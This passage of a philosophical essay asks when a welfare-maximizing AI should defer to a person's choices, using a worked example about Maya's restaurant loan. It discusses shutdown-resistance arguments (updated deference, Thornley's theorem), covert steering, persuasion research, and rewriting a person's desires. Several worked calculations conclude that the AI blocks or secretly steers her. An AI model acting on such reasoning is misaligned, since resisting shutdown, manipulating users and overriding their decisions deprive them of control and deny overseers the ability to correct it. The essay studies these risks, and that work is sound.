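An AI can reduce its uncertainty about rents, or about how Maya will feel in her third year, by collecting more data. If deference depends on this kind of uncertainty, it should fade as the AI improves. An essay on *updated deference* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) generalizes this objection. Suppose the AI doesn't know which of several goals is right but believes that people's behavior reflects the right one. It then has a reason to let them switch it off, since they will probably pursue the right goal without it. But because it can also learn about the goal from their behavior, it would do better to watch them until it has learned what it can, and then pursue the goal itself more effectively than they would. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

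*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that supports the same conclusion. Under a few assumptions about its preferences, an agent that thinks it can do more good by staying on will reliably prevent people from switching it off. A welfare maximizer that expects to do a great deal of good fits this description well.

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch model, replied to the objection in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post that published his exchange with Yudkowsky. Russell argued that an AI would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the right one from the start. An AI that started by considering a wide range of goals would act cautiously and ask permission as it converged on what people want. Even if it ended up 0.1 percent off, he thought people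 would probably get far more of what they wanted than they could achieve alone. He also argued that the AI would need people's approval to keep watching, unless watching was guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, once further evidence isn't worth the effort of collecting it, and will then act on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thinks that for any learning rule people now know how to write, this average will be disastrously far from human values. The post concludes that the two men mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

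Russell's optimism is more plausible for an AI that aims at what people want than for one that aims at their welfare. A hedonistic AI could learn every fact about human desires and remain a hedonist, because its designers would have ruled out other views of welfare. Even if Russell is right, people would keep good outcomes but not a veto, because he allows that an AI with nothing left to learn could maximize its average estimate. Whether Maya got her restaurant would then depend on the AI's calculation.

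Data may never settle which theory of welfare is true. Suppose the AI gives equal weight to hedonism and to the theory that also counts building something of her own as a benefit to Maya. G is 1 on the first theory and 0.4 on the second, so if the AI can compare them in the same unit, the average G is 0.7. Maya's refusal doesn't help the AI decide between the theories, so the average stays at 0.7, and with A, C and S at zero the AI blocks the loan.

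Her answer matters more if the rival theory is a desire theory. Say there is a 25 percent chance that she wants the restaurant so badly that, on the desire theory, stopping her would cost her 3 units. Otherwise she would be relieved and gain 1. On hedonism she gains 1 in either case. If the AI thinks the two theories are equally likely, stopping her is worth −1 on average if she wants it badly and 1 if she doesn't. Stopping her without asking is therefore worth 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5. If she answers truthfully, asking first is worth 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, because the AI stops her only if she doesn't want it badly. So the AI should ask and accept a no, even though it gives a 50 percent chance to hedonism, on which stopping her is better in either case.

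But it needs to ask only if it can't find out in some other way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) includes this among the conditions for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and human answers that carry real information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned it as a limitation of their model. An AI that watched Maya closely enough might know how badly she wanted the restaurant before she did. (It could not read off desires that she hasn't formed yet, which is a separate reason to keep her options open.)

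The AI might also doubt its own soundness. Suppose it sees a 5 percent chance that its whole model of welfare is broken, in which case stopping Maya would lower her welfare by 3 units, and a 95 percent chance that the model is sound, in which case stopping her would raise it by 1. The expected gain is 0.8. If she would refuse 90 percent of the time when the model is broken but only 10 percent of the time when it is sound, her refusal raises the chance of a broken model to 32 percent. The expected gain falls to about −0.29, and the AI leaves her alone. However, Maya loves the idea of the restaurant and would probably refuse in either case. The AI then learns nothing about its own faults from her refusal, and it stops her.

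Other people's refusals could be better evidence of a mistake. If millions of people who had happily taken the AI's advice for years all began to reject it on one subject, a flaw in the AI's model would be a good explanation. But the AI would have to consider that explanation and not attribute the refusals to a bias it already believed people had.

An AI that thinks it might misinterpret Maya's answer can sometimes do better by not hearing it. Neth notes that the theorem showing that free information is valuable assumes an agent that is certain to update its beliefs correctly. The AI could avoid misinterpreting her answer by letting it take effect automatically, but then her mistakes would take effect too.

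Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on uncertainty alone. Benavoli and colleagues propose that shutdown instructions take strict priority over the AI's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks can outweigh them. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* likewise treats deference as a separate value that ranks above the AI's ordinary goals. An AI built this way would obey an instruction even if it was sure the instruction was mistaken. A welfare maximizer would accept this ranking only if it expected it to produce more welfare than judging each refusal on its merits.

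## Is freedom worth keeping because nobody knows what it will be used for?

An uncertain AI has reason to heed Maya's refusal only if she knows something that it doesn't. The economist Friedrich Hayek defended freedom without assuming that the free person knows best. He thought that everyone is ignorant, including the wisest, and that freedom is valuable because it lets people discover things nobody yet knows. The argument comes from his book *The Constitution of Liberty*, and FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960) contains the main passage. (FEE is the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organization.) It runs roughly as follows:

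1. Whether people achieve their aims depends on countless facts, habits and skills, and nobody knows more than a tiny share of them.
2. When people act on what they know and adjust to one another, they jointly use more knowledge than any one mind could hold.
3. Some of their attempts produce something useful that nobody foresaw, and other people copy it.
4. Nobody can tell in advance which attempts these will be, so a society that allows only the promising ones will miss many of them.

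Hayek concluded that people benefit from freedom mostly through what others do with it. A freedom that one person in a million uses may do more good than one that everybody uses.

This belongs under E in the ledger, the gain to others from interfering, which is negative if stopping Maya makes other people worse off. Suppose one new restaurant in a thousand produces an idea that others copy, such as a cheap way to serve fresh food in schools, and that this improves a million lives by 0.002 units each. (On the scale assumed earlier, 0.002 units is like being one standard deviation happier for about 18 hours.) The idea is worth 2,000 units, so each opening is worth 2 units to other people on average. E is then −2 and G + E is −1, so the AI leaves Maya alone even if A, C and S are all zero.

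Unlike C and S, this loss does not shrink when the AI steers people so well that nobody notices, because the schools still go without the idea.

But the AI may not have to leave everyone free. Hayek himself wrote that unfree majorities have benefited from free minorities. Suppose any restaurateur could stumble on the same idea, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Once 693 restaurants have opened, there is an even chance that one has already found it. The next one is then worth just under 1 unit to others, so the AI starts steering people away.

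Hayek answers that a discovery usually depends on one person's particular combination of knowledge, skill and circumstances. Since we don't know who that person is, we can protect their freedom only by giving it to everyone. Suppose there are ten ideas, and each could occur to only one of 10,000 would-be restaurateurs. Each restaurateur still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one of those ten people, but the last restaurant to open is now worth as much as the first, so the AI leaves all 10,000 alone. Hayek's argument therefore supports freedom for everyone only if people are not interchangeable and the AI can't identify in advance who will make the discoveries.

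### How close could an AI come to omniscience?

Hayek conceded that if there were omniscient people, who knew even our future wants, "there would be little case for liberty". The economist David Henderson (Econlib, 2017) thinks Hayek conceded too much, because people without freedom would still be subject to government force, and a government that knew exactly what they wanted might not give it to them.

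This is a good objection to trusting governments, but it concerns their motives, and a welfare maximizer's only aim is that people's lives go well.

Hayek also thought that the wisest person knows hardly more than the most ignorant, compared with all the knowledge a civilization uses. That may well be false of an AI that can read everyone's messages and accounts. It could collect much of the knowledge now scattered among millions of people, though some of it is skill that nobody writes down. But it can't collect knowledge that doesn't exist yet, such as what Maya will learn about running her kitchen by doing it. It also couldn't predict her new recipe in full without already having the recipe.

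Free people are also hard to predict because they react to one another. If the AI announces that people on Maya's street will want noodles, three others may open noodle shops there, making the forecast for her shop wrong. Hayek noted that liberty makes complete foresight impossible.

An AI that blocks risky choices can become more accurate in a misleading way. Hayek imagined a society that prohibited every attempt that looked wasteful by current knowledge. Its people might eventually predict the results of everything they did and avoid all failure, because they no longer tried anything new. Progress would stop while plenty remained to discover. Similarly, an AI that had blocked risky restaurants for thirty years would forecast very well how the permitted ones would do, but it would have no recent evidence about the kind it blocked, so it should not conclude from its record that it has little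 left to learn.

However, the AI only needs to do better than free people would, not to be omniscient, and it could make many discoveries itself. Suppose the benefits of the school-lunch idea are spread evenly over 20 years, and the AI would find the idea itself one year after Maya's restaurant did. Her opening is then worth a twentieth as much to others, or 0.1 units instead of 2. G + E is 0.9, so the AI steers her if it can do so at no cost.

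### Experiments in living

An AI that can invent recipes may still need people to find out which lives are worth living. In the *On Liberty* chapter on individuality, Mill argued that people should be free to try "different experiments of living", as long as they don't injure others, to show in practice what different ways of life are worth. Other people can then copy what works. Maya's neighbors, for example, can learn something about their own plans by seeing whether she is delighted as well as exhausted.

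In *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, Schliesser (2024) discusses Elizabeth Anderson's reading of Mill, in which Mill's own life is the model experiment in living. Mill's father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's hedonism. At twenty he fell into a deep depression, and he later credited poetry with helping him out of it. On Anderson's reading, a life like this can test a whole conception of the good. An AI that doesn't know how to weigh achievement against security could therefore learn from people who have lived both ways and can compare them. Their reports are not decisive, because a hedonist can reply that Mill had only found a new source of pleasure in poetry.

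If an AI steers people's choices, those choices become less reliable evidence about what welfare is. An AI that is unsure what welfare is therefore has a reason to leave some people free from its influence, not just from force.

Mill thought diversity was a good only until people became much more capable of recognizing all sides of the truth. A very capable AI might decide that this time had come, and replace real experiments with simulated ones, in which no real person goes bankrupt. Simulation works well when the AI already understands the factors involved, such as how a higher rent affects a restaurant's cash flow, but it is bad at finding what the AI's model leaves out, because the simulated people come from that model. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested varied less than real people on most outcomes, so a simulated city would have too few of the unusual people who try things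 first. More detailed simulations would help, but if the simulated people could suffer, their welfare would count too, and simulating the bankruptcies would not avoid the harm.

Small voluntary trials look more promising. The AI could insure a thousand volunteers against ruin and draw lots to decide who opens a restaurant this year. In one respect, people would learn more from this than from ordinary freedom, because Mill's experiments have no control group, and people who open restaurants differ from people who don't. But insured owners may behave differently from owners with their savings at stake. A trial also tests only what somebody thought worth testing, and in Hayek's stagnant society people asked only the questions that seemed significant in light of current opinion. Trials could probably replace much of what people learn from freedom about known questions, but less of what they find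 by accident.

### Options as insurance

If nobody can tell which freedoms will matter, it makes sense to value having options in general. The philosopher Ian Carter distinguishes a freedom's specific value, which comes from what it lets someone do, from its non-specific value, which it has simply as freedom. In Carter and Costella's interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), Carter argues that if freedom is valuable as such, we have to measure how much of it people have without first judging how good each option is.

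A welfare maximizer can't accept this as a basic value unless freedom is part of welfare, but it can value options for their usefulness. Garnett, in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, lists reasons for a state not to rely entirely on its own view of which options are good. It may be mistaken, people need real challenges to know that their values are right, and everyone may gain from other people's experiments. The maximizer can use all of these. (Garnett also mentions autonomy as part of a flourishing life, and the unfairness of forcing people for reasons they reasonably reject.)

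Garnett treats spare options as insurance. If you are sure that a blue car is your best way to travel, a train is better protection against being wrong than a red car, because whatever is wrong with the blue car is probably wrong with the red one too. He also defends giving some weight to the number of options, but variety matters most for Maya. If the AI is 90 percent sure that office work suits her, leaving her ten other office jobs is poor insurance against the 10 percent chance that it is wrong. An AI could truthfully say that it offers people a great many options even if those options were thousands of nearly identical lives.

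*The importance of liberty is not in its value* argues against Carter that freedom only enables valuable actions and adds no value of its own. This objection changes little while the AI doesn't know which options Maya will need, because any of them might enable something valuable. But once the AI can tell which options she will never need, those options are worth nothing on this view, and the AI can remove them without loss.

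### Aiming at power instead of welfare

Some researchers have turned the value of options into a goal for AI systems. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI should increase people's power to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI would form no beliefs about which goals people have, because goals change and are hard to infer from behavior. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from explicit axioms and a few pragmatic choices.

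In the 2026 version, C is the chance that a person would reach a goal if she pursued it, discounted for delay. Her power in bits is log₂ of the sum of C² over all her possible goals. The exponent can be any number above 1, but they argue that 2 is a natural choice. Someone who can reach any one of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Squaring favors reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

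The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that protects those with the least. With one setting of the formula, no gain to three people with 1 bit each can make up for taking a fourth person's only bit, which summing welfare does not guarantee.

Heitzig and Potham predict from simple models that this AI would offer people a manageable number of options and make binding promises about its own behavior. It would ask for confirmation before irreversible actions but eventually obey. It might also prevent people from destroying it, and give them false beliefs about one another when this helped them coordinate. Neither paper tests these predictions on people.

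The formula gives Maya little protection. Suppose we ignore delay and count only two goals: keeping her job, which she can do for certain, and running a successful restaurant, which she has a 20 percent chance of achieving. Her power is then log₂(1² + 0.2²), or about 0.06 bits, and blocking the loan would remove all of it. If the restaurant were sure to succeed, blocking the loan would remove a full bit. So the AI puts little value on chances that are unlikely to succeed, although Hayek most wanted to protect those. It also cares about her later power, which debts would reduce, so it might well stop her.

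The most practical test so far concerns programming. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write the parts of a program that a language model finds predictable and to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They reasoned that typing predictable code gives a person little influence over the finished program.

In a double-blind study, 18 people used this assistant and an untrained one that wrote short suggestions, and 78 percent said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. In a separate test with a language model playing the programmer, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192 percent over a conventionally trained assistant.

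People may have liked the trained assistant partly because it interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. All the tests used competitive programming problems, and the programmers could reject any suggestion. The method also becomes a problem with a very capable AI, because the better the AI predicts what someone will write, the more it writes for her. If it could predict everything Maya would do, it would leave her nothing to decide.

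Increasing one person's power can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grids containing a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander. They measured how strongly the bystander's actions affected what happened next, and compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than the random one did.

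| What the assistant can do | It maximizes the user's influence | It infers and serves the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others it left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them did nothing for the user. When the assistants could freeze people, the one that served a specific goal did much worse than the one that kept the user's options open. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. This mildly supports aiming for the user's power rather than the user's estimated goals, but only in a five-by-five grid with simulated people.

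Training the assistant to value both people's influence equally helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where the bystander had lost influence, but the user reached fewer goals. A welfare maximizer would already count the bystander's welfare, but it would face the same tradeoff.

### When would a welfare maximizer drop the proxy?

A welfare maximizer could use people's power as a proxy for welfare, since power is easier to estimate. Having more options usually helps people on any theory of welfare, so the proxy is most useful to an AI that doesn't know which theory is right. But the AI would use the proxy only as long as doing so improved its estimates of welfare.

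Suppose the AI directly estimates that stopping Maya would raise her welfare by 1 unit, while a proxy based on her lost options predicts a drop of 0.5. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the AI should weight each by the inverse of its variance. When the direct estimate has twice the typical error of the proxy, it gets a fifth of the weight. The combined estimate is then 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, and the AI leaves her alone. When the two are equally accurate, the combined estimate is 0.25. When the direct estimate has half the proxy's typical error, it is 0.7. With A, C and S at zero, the AI stops her in both these cases.

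So the AI would drop the proxy gradually as it learned more, starting with the people it understood best. Heitzig and Potham describe a similar middle ground, in which an AI starts out ignorant of people's goals and then gives more weight to the ones it learns they have. Once such an AI was certain that Maya wanted only a secure income, its measure would show no loss if it closed off every other life. If she changed her mind after that, she could no longer choose one of those lives.

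### A million small mistakes or one large one

Even an AI that judges better than people do can make a mistake that affects everyone at once, which rarely happens when people choose for themselves. Suppose a million people each face a choice and err independently 20 percent of the time, and each mistake reduces welfare by 1 unit a year. Almost exactly 200,000 of them will be wrong. An AI that chooses for all of them is wrong only 1 percent of the time, but when it is, all million people bear the loss.

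The planner's expected number of mistakes is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, a twentieth as many. A risk-neutral maximizer, which compares only expected totals, prefers the planner even though it carries a 1% chance of a million mistakes.

The result can change if shared mistakes do more harm per person than separate ones. When a fifth of people fail, the others can lend them money and employ them, but nobody can do this when everyone fails together. If a shared mistake harmed each person more than 20 times as much as a separate one, the million separate choosers would do better.

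Variety can also help people correct mistakes sooner. If people who chose badly can see others doing better and copy them within a year, their mistakes lose 200,000 units in total. The planner's mistake may last longer, because nobody is living differently for comparison. Its expected loss is 10,000 units a year, which adds up to more than 200,000 if the mistake lasts over 20 years. Hayek made the related point that false beliefs behind an organization become evident only when it fails and a different kind replaces it. If a single AI ran everything, it would have no rival to replace it.

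But a maximizer could get much of this benefit with little loss of welfare by leaving 1,000 people free as a comparison group, who would make about 200 mistakes a year. If they were clearly doing better than everyone else, the AI would know that its plan was wrong. This works only if the AI measures welfare correctly. An AI that mistakes pleasure for the whole of welfare would judge both groups by pleasure alone and conclude that the people under its plan were doing very well.

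People's mistakes are not fully independent either, and an AI can make them less independent without forcing anyone. If a million people ask the same AI for career advice and most follow it, they make their own choices but share its errors. Hayek's argument depends on people actually making different choices, so it also gives an AI that defers to people's choices some reason not to give everyone the same advice.

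Reversibility matters even more. Suppose the AI has a plan for everyone that it is 95 percent sure is right. If right, the plan adds 1 unit of welfare per person each year for 50 years, and if wrong, it reduces welfare by 10 units a year. Some people already live by the plan, and in one year the AI will learn from their experience whether it is right.

| Choice | Expected gain per person |
| --- | --- |
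| Impose an irreversible plan now | 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 500 = 22.5 |
| Wait a year, then impose it only if it is right | 0.95 × 49 = 46.55 |
| Impose a reversible plan now, and cancel it after a year if it is wrong | 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 10 = 47 |

A risk-neutral AI will wait if it can't undo the plan, even though imposing the plan at once also has a positive expected gain. If it can undo the plan, imposing it immediately is slightly better than waiting. Taking reversibility into account therefore protects people from permanent changes but makes temporary ones more attractive to the AI.

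For Maya, this partly favors interference. The AI can lift a block on her loan next year, whereas she might need ten years to pay off the debts from a failed restaurant. If the AI instead steers her until she no longer wants a restaurant, she won't apply again, and the AI may never find out that it was wrong.

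## What does interference cost when the AI is very capable?

Even a block that the AI can lift next year does harm today, which is recorded in the ledger under C and S. Utilitarians have long listed such harms because they think punishment is itself a harm and must be justified by the good it does. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, calls a punishment unprofitable when it does more harm than the offense. He divides the harm into four parts. People who obey the law suffer from restraint, the pain of not being able to do what they wanted. People who break it fear punishment, and some also suffer the punishment itself. The people close to them suffer with them.

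Bentham adds circumstances that can make a normally worthwhile punishment do more harm than good, such as when there are many offenders at once, or when the community badly needs a single offender's services. Another is "the displeasure of the people" when they think, rightly or wrongly, that the offender deserves no punishment.

A welfare maximizer also has to count the cost of police and paperwork. Mill worried about needlessly adding to the power of officials, who may abuse it.

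### Which of these costs shrink?

An AI with access to the bank's systems could stop Maya's loan with almost no effort. If it blocked every forbidden loan, nobody could break the rule, so nobody would be punished or fear punishment.

The harm from restraining people doesn't shrink when the AI is very capable, and it may even grow. When a law is backed by a fine, people who care enough can break it and pay. Suppose ten of a hundred would-be restaurateurs want a restaurant so badly that they would open one despite a fine that costs them 2 units. The AI would stop those ten too. Some of them are probably deluded about their chances, but they also include the people whom restraint hurts most.

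A better-informed AI also wrongly stops fewer people, which the ledger already counts under G. The effect on abuse is harder to judge. A welfare maximizer wouldn't take bribes or hold grudges, but somebody builds and runs it, and anyone who gained control of it could bully far more people than a corrupt inspector could. Greater capability therefore reduces the harm from abuse only if the AI also becomes harder to hijack.

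Resentment depends on what Maya knows and thinks. In 2006, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested how people react to control. One player chose how much effort to make for another, who could first impose a minimum. On average, players did less when the other player imposed a minimum, which Falk and Kosfeld attribute to feeling mistrusted. If someone who already planned to exceed the minimum does less once it is imposed, they are reacting only to the control. Psychologists describe a related response called reactance, in which people want a freedom more, and try to get it back, when they feel that someone is threatening it.

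The hidden cost of control may be small. Three repetitions of the experiment with 364 people largely contradicted the original and found mostly low costs. In another version, the cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. That result is not reassuring for an AI that manages people, because nobody vets its plans in return. All these players also gave up only small sums in a laboratory, so their reactions are a poor guide to how angry Maya would be about losing her restaurant.

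If the more capable AI overrides Maya openly, the ledger's C of 0.05 is realistic only if she hardly minds. Suppose that anger made up 0.3 of the less capable AI's C of 0.4, and enforcement made up the other 0.1. Perfect enforcement would then reduce C only to 0.3. With A at 0.15 and S at 0.5, the total would be 0.95, so the AI would still override her, but only just. If she were slightly angrier, with C above 0.35, it would leave her alone.

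The figure for S may be much too low. If a million people hear what happened to Maya, a total loss of 0.5 units is 0.0000005 units each. On the scale assumed earlier, that is equivalent to being one standard deviation less happy for about 16 seconds. If worry instead made each of them that much less happy for an hour, the total loss would be about 114 units, which no plausible gain to Maya could justify.

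An AI's skill can indirectly reduce people's fear of interference. If the AI is accurate and publishes its criteria, people with safe plans can stop worrying, and overrides may become too common to make the news. But people with risky plans will still be afraid, with good reason, however accurate the AI is.

People can't be angry about or afraid of interference they don't know about, so a maximizer has a strong incentive to interfere in ways they won't notice. Bentham again anticipated part of this in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which calls punishment needless where instruction would stop a practice just as effectively and with less harm. By instruction he meant "informing the understanding", which sounds like honest advice. An AI that cared only about the result would also consider less honest kinds of persuasion.

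### Persuasion as a cheap substitute

The best evidence that AI can out-persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

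The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while a conversation with a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

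An AI might therefore talk Maya out of her restaurant without lying. A single fact about quitting a job had no detectable effect on visitors to Levitt's website, but the AI in these experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. It could choose only true ones, about rents, burnout and bankruptcies.

Most of the effect fades with time. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading protects Maya's long-term opinions better than it protects a single decision. If the landlord's offer expires on Friday, the AI only has to keep her from accepting it until then. The AI would have to persuade her again if she still wanted a restaurant next spring, which would take little effort but give her another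 chance to notice what it was doing.

People also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People tend to think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. Maya might object less to the AI's advice for the same reason, and the AI could mistake her silence for agreement.

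Covert persuasion has been much less effective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

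This challenges the assumption that an AI can steer people both powerfully and without their noticing. If the most effective methods are also visible, Maya has a chance to walk away from the conversation. Disclosure can also weaken persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions before the chat. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 UK policy issues studied, while a simpler label had little effect. A maximizer that expected to improve Maya's life by persuading her would have a reason not to show her such a card.

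The chatbot in the eight-week study had to wait until someone mentioned the policy, which may not have happened often. Maya, by contrast, talks about her restaurant constantly. An AI that also chose her news, her search results and the order of her messages would not have to wait for her to mention it.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds little sign of AI persuasion working in real politics, and argues that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is getting people's attention. In one campaign for the 2026 US midterm elections, chatbots texted voters and only 1.7 percent replied. Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion easy because the participants have agreed to listen. That is a fair reason to doubt that chatbots will soon decide elections, but Maya, like those participants, is already listening, because she asked the AI to help with her business plan. Tadepalli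 also sets aside the case of an AI that controls what a platform recommends, which is closer to what a very capable maximizer could do.

Current AI systems probably can't steer most people secretly and reliably on questions those people care about. But these systems can already have a large effect on someone who sits down to talk with them, and a more capable AI could arrange for that conversation to happen at the right moment.

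### Why approval is a poor alarm

An AI trying to avoid steering people badly might track how satisfied they were. If Maya rated its advice highly, it could take the high rating as a sign that nothing had gone wrong.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust that sign. The study used AI classifiers to look for conversations that could disempower the user by distorting her beliefs, replacing her moral judgments, or taking over personal decisions and actions. For example, some users asked the chatbot Claude what to write to a romantic partner and then seemed to send its words unchanged. Among 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, each severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Moderate or severe forms appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

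In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with user ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. When users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, their ratings were still above average. When they had acted against their own values, or accepted moral judgments that weren't really theirs, their ratings were well below average, often because they had come to regret it. One typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval therefore falls once a person notices that something is wrong, but she doesn't notice successful steering.

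These ratings don't show that disempowering advice caused the approval. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Some may like having someone else decide, and a hedonist might count their relief as a benefit.

An experiment avoids some of these problems. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. People whom the AI pushed toward the conspiracy were more satisfied than people whom it pushed away. They rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and said they trusted AI more.

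People's disapproval is a useful warning only if they disapprove of bad advice more often than good advice. Suppose 10 percent of the AI's advice is bad, and people approve of 80 percent of the good advice and 85 percent of the bad. When someone approves, the chance that the advice was bad rises from 10 percent to about 10.6 percent. An AI that sought more approval would therefore tend to give slightly worse advice.

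The AI could do better by asking people months later, after they had seen the results and talked to someone else. That would catch many mistakes that people regret, but not steering that also changed what they would regret.

### What steering takes away when every option stays open

If the AI talks Maya out of her restaurant, the bank will still lend to her and the landlord will still rent to her, so it is hard to say what she has lost. The philosopher David Enoch looks for an answer in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023). Nudges are changes to the circumstances of a choice that predictably influence people without forcing them.

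Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Non-alienation means living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the final word. A person can have one without the other, as in Enoch's example of a dieter. If the dieter eats a fancy dessert, he has the final word but acts against a commitment he cares about. If his son takes the dessert away over his protests, his life fits that commitment better, but he loses the final word.

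Enoch thinks that even a good nudge, which seems to respect both values, is missing something because it cuts the connection between them. Suppose an employer automatically enrolls a worker who cares about her old age in a pension plan. She ends up with savings that fit her commitments, and she could have refused by ticking a box. But her savings fit her commitments because the employer chose a good default, not because she used her control over the decision.

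He compares this to knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time has a true belief, and had good reason to trust the clock, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. The truth and her reasons are both present, but they aren't connected in the right way. (The clock is a standard example in philosophy rather than Enoch's own.)

The same can be true of Maya. If she cares deeply about security, keeping her job fits her commitments, and she made the final decision herself. But her choice fits them because the AI chose which facts she read and on which evening, and she can't detect this from how autonomous she feels.

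Enoch also imagines raising the subject of a vacation with your partner only after a good dinner, because she is more likely to give in then. Doing this once is a small thing, but a relationship in which nearly every conversation worked that way would fall far short of respecting her autonomy. An AI that knew Maya's moods could time everything it told her this way.

Enoch assumes that autonomy is part of welfare, so a maximizer that agreed with him would add this loss to A. But he doesn't say how large the loss is. It is presumably smaller than the loss from an open override, since a nudge leaves Maya both the final decision and a life that fits her commitments. So Enoch explains well what is wrong with steering Maya, but an AI that expects to gain a whole unit by steering her would probably still do it.

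### Making Maya want the job

The AI could go beyond changing one decision and change what Maya wants. Over a few years it might introduce her to colleagues she likes, praise her work when she is tired of cooking, and let her hear mostly about restaurateurs who hate their lives. Eventually she would want the secure job and find it odd that she had ever wanted anything else.

On a theory that counts only a person's present desires, changing Maya's desires can be the best thing the AI could do for her. Suppose her wish for a restaurant has a strength of 5 and her wish for security a strength of 3, and her score is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus that of her frustrated ones. A successful restaurant satisfies both wishes, and a failed one frustrates both. The AI can reduce her wish for a restaurant to 1 and increase her wish for security to 7.

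| What the AI does | Score by the desires she then has | Score by her original desires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lets her try, with a 20 percent chance of success | 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 8 = −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Blocks the loan | 3 − 5 = −2 | −2 |
| Makes her want the job | 7 − 1 = 6 | −2 |

Making her want the job is exactly as bad as blocking the loan if we judge by her original desires, but it is very good if we judge by her new ones, and she no longer has any objection to it. An AI with this theory of welfare would do the same whenever a desire is easier to change than to satisfy, teaching people to want whatever they already have.

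A hedonistic AI could do the same thing because contentment is pleasant. Its calculation would at least depend on how Maya felt, so it would gain nothing from giving her a strong desire for a job that bored her.

One response is to judge the change by the desires Maya had before it. This rules out the trick, but it also counts much ordinary growth as a loss. Maya may some day lose interest in restaurants on her own, and that need not make her worse off, just as people who wanted to be astronauts at eight are not worse off at forty for having lost interest.

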